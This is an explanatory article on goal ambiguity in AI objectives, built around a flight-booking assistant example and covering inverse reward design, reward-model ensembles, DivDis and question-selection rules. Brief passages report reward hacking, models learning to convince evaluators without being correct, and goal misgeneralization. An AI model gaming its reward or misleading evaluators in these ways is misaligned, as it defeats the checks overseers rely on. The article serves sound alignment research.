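# Active learning and goal ensembles for reducing ambiguity in AI objectives

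## Why an AI's objective can fit its examples and still be wrong

The objective of an AI system is the standard by which it ranks actions or outcomes. A chess program ranks positions by its chance of winning, and an assistant that buys flights might rank tickets by price. People rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the system a partial description, such as a scoring formula, some examples, or a list of rules. Several different goals often fit that description equally well. These goals produce the same rankings in ordinary cases and different ones only in rare or new situations, called edge cases, where the system may turn out to have been pursuing the wrong goal all along.

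Active learning and goal ensembles are methods for reducing this ambiguity. A goal ensemble is a set of candidate goals, all still compatible with the evidence, that a system keeps instead of settling on one. In active learning, the system chooses which questions to ask a person. A system that combines the two asks about cases where its candidate goals disagree.

The answers should reveal the intended goal, which is what the people responsible for the system want it to pursue, whether or not they have managed to state it. Sometimes no such goal exists. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists as an open problem how to define a user's true goals when the user's preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. The simplest cases, which also best show how the method works, are those where people know what they want but have failed to say it.

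### How people give a system its goal

The most direct way to give an AI an objective is to write a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome or step. Reward functions are hard to write well, so designers tend to watch the system misbehave, patch the formula and watch again. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this procedure ensures good behaviour only in the environment where the designers observed the system.

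An AI's objective can also be learned from examples of what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. Another method is to have people compare two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers from a chatbot, and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour or text by how much people would approve of it. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the main obstacle to wider use of learned rewards is that the data fit more than one reward function, so the algorithm may recover a different one from the one people had in mind.

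Developers can also specify an objective through written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish "specifications" or "constitutions" that describe how their language models should behave, but two careful readers can apply the same sentence differently. Any method of specifying an objective produces a proxy, a stated or learned goal that stands in for the intended one and may differ from it in some cases.

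### Alice and the overnight flight

Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example, slightly simplified here, in which Alice has an assistant that buys her flights. She likes cheap tickets, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she tells the assistant only to minimize the price. It chooses between two daytime flights, a $7 nonstop and a $6 flight with one stop, and buys the $6 ticket. Alice would have preferred the nonstop, so she adds a penalty of $5 per stop. The assistant now picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the assistant never made a mistake that would have reminded her of them.

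Two goals now fit everything the assistant has seen. Goal A is the price plus $5 for each stop. Goal B also adds $3 for an overnight flight. The table gives the total cost of four flights under each goal, and the assistant buys the flight with the lowest total.

| Flight | Cost under Goal A | Cost under Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| $7, nonstop, daytime (training) | 7 | 7 |
| $6, one stop, daytime (training) | 11 | 11 |
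| $6, nonstop, overnight (new) | 6 | 9 |
| $8, nonstop, daytime (new) | 8 | 8 |

The two columns are identical for the training flights. Given the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one, an AI with Goal A would choose the overnight flight, while an AI with Goal B, which is what Alice wants, would choose the daytime one.

A and B are only two of the goals that fit. If *s* is the penalty on a stop and *n* is the penalty on an overnight flight, the correct choice in training implies that 7 is less than 6 + *s*, so *s* must be more than 1. That choice doesn't constrain *n*, which could be zero, 50, or even negative for a traveller who likes to sleep on the plane. On the new pair of flights, the daytime ticket is better if 6 + *n* is more than 8, which means *n* is more than 2. So for this purchase, the assistant only needs to know whether Alice's penalty on an overnight flight is more or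 less than $2.

### Why more examples may not help

A thousand more shopping trips would not narrow down *n* if every flight on offer left in the daytime. The learner's uncertainty depends on which cases the examples cover, and some ambiguities remain however much data it has. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe these remaining ambiguities mathematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let R\* be the true reward function, and let f be the process that turns a reward function into data, such as demonstrations or comparisons. Even with unlimited data, the learner can end up with any reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*).

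This ambiguity is often harmless. If g is the use someone wants to make of the reward function, such as computing the best way to act, the ambiguity does no harm as long as every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R\*). A goal that doubles every cost in Goal A always picks the same flights as Goal A, so nobody needs to ask Alice which of the two she means. Skalse and colleagues found that many common kinds of data are enough to compute the best behaviour, provided the environment stays the same.

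A reward function that fits its training data can still be wrong when the environment changes. Suppose a flight arrives late half the time. One reward function gives 10 points for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, and a perverse one gives 0 for on time and 10 for late. Buying a ticket averages 5 points under both, so a learner whose data reflect only averages cannot tell them apart. If the airline improves and is late only one time in ten, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and use, a reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still assign that action any average value. The result requires rewards that depend on the action's outcome, as they do in this example.

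When several goals fit the data equally well, which one a model learns depends partly on the learning algorithm's biases, which often favour simple patterns, and partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set a neural network's starting state. In a language model, earlier training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences fit a taste for affordable things and a taste for American things equally well. Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions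 on political questions.

Li and colleagues' proposed remedy is to give the model the reasons before the examples. This is a real alternative to asking questions, but it only works if somebody has written down the right reason, and Alice had not thought of overnight flights at all. There is also some evidence that it works less well for rules that training does not illustrate. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports inconsistent results for rules that the researchers left out of fine-tuning, and weaker results when they also replaced demonstrations of those rules in the earlier documents with descriptions.

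### Underspecified, malspecified or unskilled

Alice's price-only formula was malspecified, meaning it gave a definite but wrong verdict. Her evidence after the correction is underspecified, meaning it fits several goals that give different verdicts in some cases.

Misspecified rewards occur in commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's chatbots began to mention goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers containing those words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where users had not selected that personality. The reward scored the wrong thing, though nothing about it was ambiguous. *International AI Safety Report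 2026* (2026) describes a more worrying experiment, in which training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

Goal A can fall under either heading, depending on how the assistant interprets it. If the assistant treats "price plus $5 per stop" as Alice's complete and final instruction, the goal is malspecified, because following it means buying the overnight ticket. But the assistant can also treat the formula only as evidence that Alice was content with its results on the flights she had seen, which leaves open what she wants for overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues build on this second reading, which they take from an earlier method called inverse reward design. This reading matters for what follows because a system that regards its formula as final has no reason to ask anyone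 about it.

Lack of skill is a separate fault. If the assistant holds Goal B but misreads 23:50 as a morning departure, it will buy an overnight flight, and asking Alice about her wishes would not have prevented that. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the two faults by whether the system could do the intended task in the new situation. Provisionally, it counts a system as able to do the task if a little further tuning would be enough. If the system is able but competently does something else that matched the intended goal in training, the paper calls the failure goal misgeneralization. Researchers have produced this failure in several simple games, and it can happen even when every piece of feedback in training was correct.

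In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. The model said this was incorrect, then in the same reply gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. It can evidently add, but it misjudged when to contradict a user. Murray and colleagues blame the way developers assemble training data, in chunks that each demonstrate a behaviour but seldom show when that behaviour doesn't apply.

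### Where the problem was first stated

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization in Berkeley, introduced the problem to the field. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called it "ambiguity identification" and described the task as finding the dimensions about which the training data give no information, then asking the operators about them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed it as the first of eight research topics and connected it with existing work in machine learning.

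Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable in which an army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so it has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The story is probably a fable, since different versions disagree on what the photographs showed. Taylor and colleagues also describe a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognize kinds of insects on microscope slides. The classifier succeeded by measuring air bubbles, whose size varied with the day the slide was made.

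Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training examples included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification. They saw active learning as a starting point. In active learning, a learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will rule some of them out. One strict variant, called KWIK for "knows what it knows", classifies a case only when all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise refers it to a human.

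A second topic on Taylor and colleagues' list shows why rare cases matter. A system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then told to make screwdrivers, may produce extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap and still count as screwdrivers under the simplest rule that fits the examples. A rule that admits only the 10,000 originals would also be useless, because the system could then make nothing. Taylor and colleagues wanted a "conservative concept" between these two, one that leaves out the edge cases, and suggested defining it as the set of things that are unambiguously screwdrivers. Edge cases are a concern because a system searching for the best score will seek them out when they score well. If overnight flights are cheap because most travellers dislike them, an assistant with Goal A will look for those flights.

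Noticing an ambiguity is also a different task from drawing a boundary precisely. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness and asks its user about meaningless images at intermediate light levels. The user answers "not a tank" each time, so the classifier learns a precise boundary for the wrong concept. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) raises a similar concern about systems that learn human values. Such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after its operators had lost interest.

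Even a capable system may need to ask people what they want, because general knowledge can't settle what a particular person prefers. A current language model surely knows that many travellers hate overnight flights. That is a good reason to put Goal B on the list, since such flights might matter to Alice, but it doesn't establish whether she would pay more than $2 to avoid one. A commenter on Arbital's page thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what people meant, so the real difficulty lay in motivation. There is some truth in this, and Soares had already observed that a system able to work out what its makers intended need not act on it.

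### The loop

The combined method is a loop. Alice's assistant keeps both Goal A and Goal B and looks for a choice on which they predict different replies. Asking again about the $7 nonstop and the $6 flight with a stop would waste Alice's time, because both goals predict the same reply. They predict different replies when the choice is between the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one, so the assistant asks about that pair, and Alice picks the $8 flight.

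Goal A predicted the opposite answer. The assistant can discard Goal A or, if it allows for the chance that Alice misread the question, lower that goal's probability and raise Goal B's. The updated probabilities of the candidate goals are called the posterior. The assistant then buys the $8 ticket, or asks another question if the remaining goals would lead to different choices on a purchase it has to make. The version that Mindermann and colleagues built differs in that it asks Alice to choose between two scoring formulas, which she can judge by the flights they would select.

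The loop can only find a goal that is on the list. Suppose Alice also refuses to fly through a certain airport, and no candidate goal mentions airports. Since airports don't affect how Goal A or Goal B rates a flight, the assistant will never ask about them. It will finish the loop confident in Goal B and book her through the airport she avoids. Taylor and colleagues noted the same weakness in KWIK learning, whose useful guarantees hold only when the set of hypotheses includes a correct one.

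## How a set of candidate goals is built and kept

The example gave Alice's flight assistant two candidate goals. A real system needs a source of candidates, and that source limits what its later questions can cover. Engineers either define a space of possible goals and calculate how probable each one is, or train several models on the same data and treat each model as a candidate.

### Working back from the proxy

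Inverse reward design uses a designer's formula as evidence to calculate how probable each candidate goal is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to pick a formula that produces good behaviour, by their own true standard, in the situations they have in mind.

Let *w* be the true goal and *p* the proxy that the designer writes down. Let V(*w*, *p*) be the average value, judged by *w*, of the behaviour that *p* produces in the training environment. The probability that a designer with goal *w* writes *p* is then

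P(*p* | *w*) = exp(β · V(*w*, *p*)) / Z(*w*)

where Z(*w*) adds up exp(β · V(*w*, *p*′)) over every proxy *p*′ that the designer could have written. The number β measures how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the designer almost always finds the best proxy on offer. Bayes' rule turns the formula round to give the probability of each goal once the proxy is known:

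P(*w* | *p*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · V(*w*, *p*)) / Z(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence came in.

Suppose Alice could have written only two formulas, "price" and "price plus $5 per stop", and was thinking of two daytime flights, a $7 nonstop and a $6 flight with one stop. She chose "price plus $5 per stop", which leads to the $7 ticket, while "price" would have led to the $6 one. The table shows what her choice implies for four candidate goals if β = 1 and value is minus the total cost.

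| Candidate goal | Prior | Chance of writing "price plus $5 per stop" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 25% | 27% | 11% |
| Price, $5 per stop (Goal A) | 25% | 98% | 39% |
| Price, $3 for overnight | 25% | 27% | 11% |
| Price, $5 per stop, $3 for overnight (Goal B) | 25% | 98% | 39% |

The probability that Alice minds stops has risen from 50% to nearly 80%. The probability that she minds overnight flights is still exactly 50%. Neither training flight leaves at night, so the overnight penalty adds nothing to V for either formula, and her choice of formula carries no information about it. (If the prior had linked the two penalties, perhaps because people who hate stops usually hate night flights too, learning about one would have shifted the other.)

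Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target, prefers dirt paths to grass, and has never thought about lava. Training contains no lava, so any penalty on it would have produced the same behaviour, and the posterior leaves the penalty as uncertain as before. The same thing happens with features that always occur together. In another version, the robot has two sensors that agree about the terrain throughout training. Only the sum of their weights affects what the robot does there, so the posterior doesn't show which sensor the designer meant it to rely on. When lava appears, it gives the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other.

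The method requires information about which situations the designer was considering. Otherwise, a system cannot distinguish a penalty the designer deliberately set to zero from one the designer forgot to set. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each alternative proxy in Z poses a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternatives. The other treats the proxy's behaviour in training as though the designer had demonstrated it β times, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those imaginary demonstrations. Both produce a sample of weightings from the posterior, which is the system's goal ensemble. Their simulated robot used such a sample to plan cautiously around lava.

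Sampling is practical when a goal consists of weights on a few features. A neural reward model may have millions of parameters, and the matrix that records how their uncertainties are related grows with the square of that number, so a million parameters would need a trillion entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this by training the network briefly, finding the few directions in which its parameters moved most, and tracking uncertainty only along those directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the posterior using only that answer. The paper's ensemble baseline instead retrains every member on all the answers so far. In simulated control tasks, the method needed no more answers than four common alternatives to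 learn preferences, and it ran much faster. However, it ignores any candidate goal that lies outside the chosen directions.

### Several reward models from different starting points

A simpler way to get a set of candidates is to train a reward model several times, changing only the random seed, and keep all the results. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same feedback data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

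The 25 models performed almost identically on data like those they had trained on. In judging summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when the researchers used the models to choose among 16 new candidate outputs for a prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. The preference data had left the goal underspecified, so what each model learned to reward depended partly on chance.

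Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to make the same overestimates. Eisenstein and colleagues had each ensemble pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with summaries from the original language model. Ensembles of five separately pretrained models won 90% of these comparisons, ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and a single reward model won 85.3% on average. Separate pretraining is the most expensive way to vary the members, and few developers would pay for it at today's model sizes.

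Comparing ensemble members' raw scores can also overstate their disagreement. Preference data are used to fit only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data just as well. If one member scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11, they agree about which answer is better and by how much, but the score for each answer looks very uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Both members would then score the answers close to 0.5 and −0.5.

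### Small heads on one frozen language model

A now common design that needs less compute uses a single language model with frozen parameters. The model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text. Several small neural networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score. The average of the scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such designs, adds a training penalty that keeps each head close to its random starting point, so the heads remain different.

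*RewardUQ* compares this design with three others. One trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters spread through the language model. Another, dropout, repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model and records how much the score moves. The last design has only one head, which is linear, and calculates a posterior over its weights. For an answer with embedding *z*, its uncertainty is

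u = √(*z*ᵀ H⁻¹ *z*)

The matrix H starts from the prior and grows with every training comparison, in the directions in which the two answers' embeddings differ. If no pair in the data differs in some direction, H does not grow there and the uncertainty stays at its prior value, much as it did for the penalty on lava.

Heads that share a frozen model can't use information that its embedding leaves out. If the embedding doesn't encode whether a flight leaves at night, adding more heads won't produce one that penalizes night flights. LoRA adapters can change the embedding itself, which may explain why LoRA ensembles did better than linear heads at preventing reward hacking, as *UMM-RM* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work. In reward hacking, a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model.

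*RewardUQ* trained the four designs on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The paper's main metric rewards confident correct judgements and penalizes confident wrong ones. A judgement counts as confident when the plausible ranges for the two answers' scores do not overlap. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the small heads on one dataset.

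The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of design. The two designs with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was generic. With a generic model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. Most earlier studies used generic models, so some of their conclusions about which design is best may reflect the starting model rather than the design. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

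A reward model is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer the first answer, they do so about 70% of the time. Average calibration looked respectable in the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, with an average gap between predicted and actual rates below 10 percentage points for every design. The smaller model made most of its predictions near 50% and was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%. However, these figures are averages over a benchmark, and edge cases are rare, so a reward model could score well and still be confidently wrong about overnight flights. *RewardUQ* also deliberately did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-trained language models.

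### Why agreement is weak evidence

A system that asks about disagreements needs its candidate goals to disagree when one of them is wrong. Suppose each of five reward models is wrong about 20% of edge cases. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in about one edge case in 3,000. If all five have learned the same shortcut, they will be wrong together in one in five, and the system won't ask about those cases because the models agree.

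Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind when they trained language models to score well with an ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When training rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members scored them as improvements. A system that asked people only about disagreements would therefore not have asked whether they wanted more lists.

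Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about borderline cases but too little about cases far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training a language model against a reward model pushes its output towards text far from that data.

Adding members does not solve this. Each member's score can be modeled as the true score, plus a bias that all members share, plus an error of its own. Averaging *n* members shrinks the individual errors in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many members halve them, but the shared bias stays the same size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for the trained language model. As the ensemble grows, the model's performance approaches what training on the members' common average would give,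 which matches training on the true reward if the shared bias is zero. Zero bias is unlikely when the members are fine-tuned from the same base model.

### Training the candidates to disagree

If chance does not make the candidates different enough, they can be trained to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for this, DivDis, and explains it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label these photographs perfectly using either the animal or the background. Because training usually favours simple patterns, every classifier in an ordinary ensemble may rely on the background.

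DivDis trains several heads on a shared network, using the labelled photographs and a second, unlabelled collection that combines animals and backgrounds differently. Every head must label the first collection correctly. On the second, training penalizes mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about another's.

Suppose four unlabelled photographs show a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. An animal classifier labels them cow, cow, camel, camel, and a background classifier labels them cow, camel, cow, camel. Knowing one classifier's label doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads would share one bit, and so would two heads that always gave opposite labels. A head and its exact opposite depend on the same feature, which is why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement.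 Another term in the training loss stops heads from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. They also let the ordinary ensemble use extra labels to choose the better of its two members, but this raised its score only to 36.0% because neither member was a good candidate.

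When the set contained a good candidate, very few labels were enough to select it. DivDis with 4 labels beat two methods that retrained a model on 128. It also needed far fewer labels than those methods when it chose the pictures to label at random, so much of its advantage came from the set of candidates rather than from how it chose the pictures.

DivDis needs unlabelled cases in which the competing features predict different labels. For Alice's assistant, a timetable that included overnight flights would do, even with no record of which ones she would buy. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that performance depends heavily on the mixture of cases in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature was unrelated to the correct label in that data. A rival method, D-BAT, which unlike DivDis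 rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the misleading feature always pointed to the wrong label. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mixture differed from the one that suited it best. In practice nobody knows the mixture in advance, since measuring it would require the missing labels.

The choice of pretrained model also mattered. Replacing the best model with the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and no model was best on both of the datasets that Benoit and colleagues used for this comparison. Keeping more candidates did not make up the loss. With one of the second-best models, DivDis scored 49.4% on the bird pictures with two heads and 48.4% with five.

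A varied set also needs some bias towards sensible candidates, partly because there are so many possible candidates. There are more than a million ways to put one of two labels on each of 20 unlabelled pictures, and a flexible enough network can produce any of them while fitting the labelled data perfectly. Benoit and colleagues proved that a set can contain almost twice as many candidates as there are unlabelled cases, with every pair disagreeing on at least half of those cases, and still include none that does better than guessing. In these experiments, the bias came from the network's design and pretraining.

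### Goals that the evidence cannot separate

Some ambiguities are harmless, such as doubling every cost in Goal A. Another example is potential shaping, which gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Here γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so the best way to act stays the same. Skalse and colleagues catalogue these transformations for several kinds of data, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same approach to inverse reinforcement learning. When candidate goals differ only in harmless ways, a system can keep one and drop the rest.

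The problem arises when goals predict the same answers but lead to different behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen when people compare short stretches of behaviour by total reward. Suppose a game ends when the player reaches the exit, and the player loses one point per step. The best plan is to leave quickly. Adding two points to every step makes it best never to leave. But the addition raises the totals of two equally long stretches by the same amount, so comparing them cannot show which reward is right.

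Perfectly consistent answers have a related weakness, because they show the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. Alice may always prefer arriving early to arriving on time, and on time to late, but this doesn't show whether she would give up a certain on-time arrival for an even chance of early or late. The same paper proves that in some environments even unlimited noiseless preferences are not enough to find the best behaviour.

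Someone who chooses inconsistently can be more informative than someone who always picks the better option. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the standard model, in which a person is more likely to pick the better option when the difference in value is larger. If that model is accurate and the person sees everything that happened, then with enough choices, their frequencies determine the value of every complete run up to a constant, and therefore the best behaviour. Real people may choose inconsistently for other reasons, such as tiredness, and the inference would then be wrong.

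More answers of the same kind do not resolve such an ambiguity, but a different kind of question may. In the game with the exit, comparing a short run with a long one would be enough. Skalse and colleagues rank sources of data by what each one leaves undetermined, and they cite earlier work in which observing the same person across several tasks reduced the ambiguity. They also show that if one step loses a distinction, no later calculation that relies only on that step's output can recover it.

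### When the intended goal is missing

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by how well it predicts the evidence, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever Alice says, while the probabilities of the other goals still add up to one. Her assistant could therefore become confident in Goal B and miss her objection to an airport. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that probably no weighting would capture what the designer wanted if their robot had to express every goal as a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in the ground beneath it. DivDis has the same weakness, since labels can only help it choose among the heads it has already trained.

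Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained an ensemble of neural networks to score a robot's movements without a preset list of features. When a factory worker teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg, for example, such a list might include the arm's distance from the chair and the angle of the leg. Earlier methods inferred only how much each listed feature mattered, so they fell short when the person wanted something that was not on the list. Mehta and Losey's robot learned new and unexpected tasks more accurately than those methods, both in simulation and with real users.

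A wider space of goals can include the right one, but it also includes a vast number of senseless goals that fit the same few demonstrations. A fixed list of price, stops and departure time cannot express Alice's objection to the airport. A neural network that takes the whole ticket as input could, but all five networks her assistant keeps may still have learned goals that ignore the airport.

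## How the next question is chosen

With 100 flights to choose from, an assistant could ask Alice to compare 4,950 pairs. Each comparison would be a query, which is a single question asked of a person. A request for a label is another kind of query. The assistant's candidate goals rank many of those pairs the same way, so it needs a selection rule, a formula that scores the possible queries and picks the next one.

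### Disagreement and elimination

The simplest rule treats the candidate goals as a committee. The system predicts the person's answer under each goal and asks the question on which the predictions differ most. Zhou and Biyik measure this disagreement by the variance of the predictions across the ensemble. The rule is commonly used with neural reward models because it needs only a few trained models, not a full posterior.

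Counting votes ignores how strongly each goal favours its choice. Suppose one flight is worth a cent more than another under one goal and a cent less under a second goal. The vote splits evenly, but Alice could hardly tell the flights apart under either goal, so her answer would reveal almost nothing about which goal is hers.

A second rule, volume removal, picks the question that should eliminate the most candidates. If people never made mistakes, this would be the strategy of a good player of twenty questions, who tries to halve the possibilities each time. Because people do make mistakes, a system usually lowers the weight of a goal that predicted the other answer, without striking it out. Let *p* be the chance of the first answer, averaged over the candidates. For a question with two possible answers, the expected share of weight removed is

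1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

which is highest, at one half, when *p* is 50%.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule, volume removal, gives its top score to a question that shows the person the same behaviour twice, because each answer then has a 50% chance under every candidate. Near-duplicates score almost as well. A household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, on a range from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Volume removal had worked well in earlier studies, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest this was because the programs searching for the best question tended to stop at a good one before they reached the useless one with the top score.

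### Information gain

Information gain repairs this flaw by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person. For a query *Q*,

information gain(*Q*) = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer | goal)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the person will reply. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's goal. The second term is large when the options are nearly tied or the person is prone to slips, so a question that Alice can't answer reliably scores badly even if the system has no idea what she will say.

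The result equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the goal. Working with answers is easier, though, because a comparison has only two possible answers, while there may be millions of candidate goals.

Suppose Goal A (price plus $5 per stop) and Goal B (which adds $3 for an overnight flight) are equally likely, and Alice never makes a mistake. The goals predict opposite choices between the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. The question therefore yields 1 bit, which is enough to identify her goal. Asking her to choose between the $7 nonstop and the $6 flight with a stop yields 0 bits, because both goals predict the same choice.

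The table repeats the exercise for an Alice who sometimes errs, using the standard model of human choice, in which she picks an option with probability proportional to exp(−cost).

| Question | Chance of first option under A | Under B | Expected share removed | H(answer) | H(answer) if goal known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 overnight or $8 daytime | 88% | 27% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 bits |
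| $7 nonstop or $6 with one stop | 98% | 98% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two identical $8 flights | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten $6 overnight trips or ten $8 daytime trips | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

Volume removal rates the identical flights as highly as the best question in the table. Information gain gives them nothing. It also rates the package of ten trips well above the single trip, because the stakes are ten times larger and Alice is less likely to slip. (This depends on the model of her mistakes. If she finds packages confusing, the score is wrong.)

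Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks. Learning was faster with information gain, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. The researchers then tested both rules with people, 15 in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

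In the same paper, a designer can subtract a penalty from each question's score, and the robot stops asking when no question scores above zero. The penalty has to be stated in bits, which is awkward because a bit about overnight flights may matter to Alice, while a bit about something that never affects a purchase does not.

All these rules choose one question at a time, without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that doing this with information gain is nearly as good as planning the whole sequence. However, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-wrote, reports that no such guarantee is known.

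Information gain's advantage over simpler rules has held up with neural networks. Zhou and Biyik compared disagreement, plain uncertainty about the answer, and information gain, using five methods of tracking uncertainty. They ran 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and simulated answers. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods, so a developer who picks one of the other two rules may do worse than by choosing questions at random.

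Asking one question at a time is slow, because the system has to update its posterior and search again after every reply. Sending out a batch lets several people answer at once, but the highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical. If the assistant's best question compares a $6 overnight flight with an $8 daytime one, its second best may compare a $6.10 overnight flight with the same daytime one, and Alice's answer to the first makes the second question redundant. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) addresses this with a mathematical method that favours batches of questions that are both informative and different from each other.

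### Choosing between formulas and setting weights

A comparison of two behaviours yields at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one goal among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, so it would need at least 20 comparisons, even if all were perfectly chosen and answered. A choice among five options can yield up to 2.3 bits. A question can also ask directly about the reward function.

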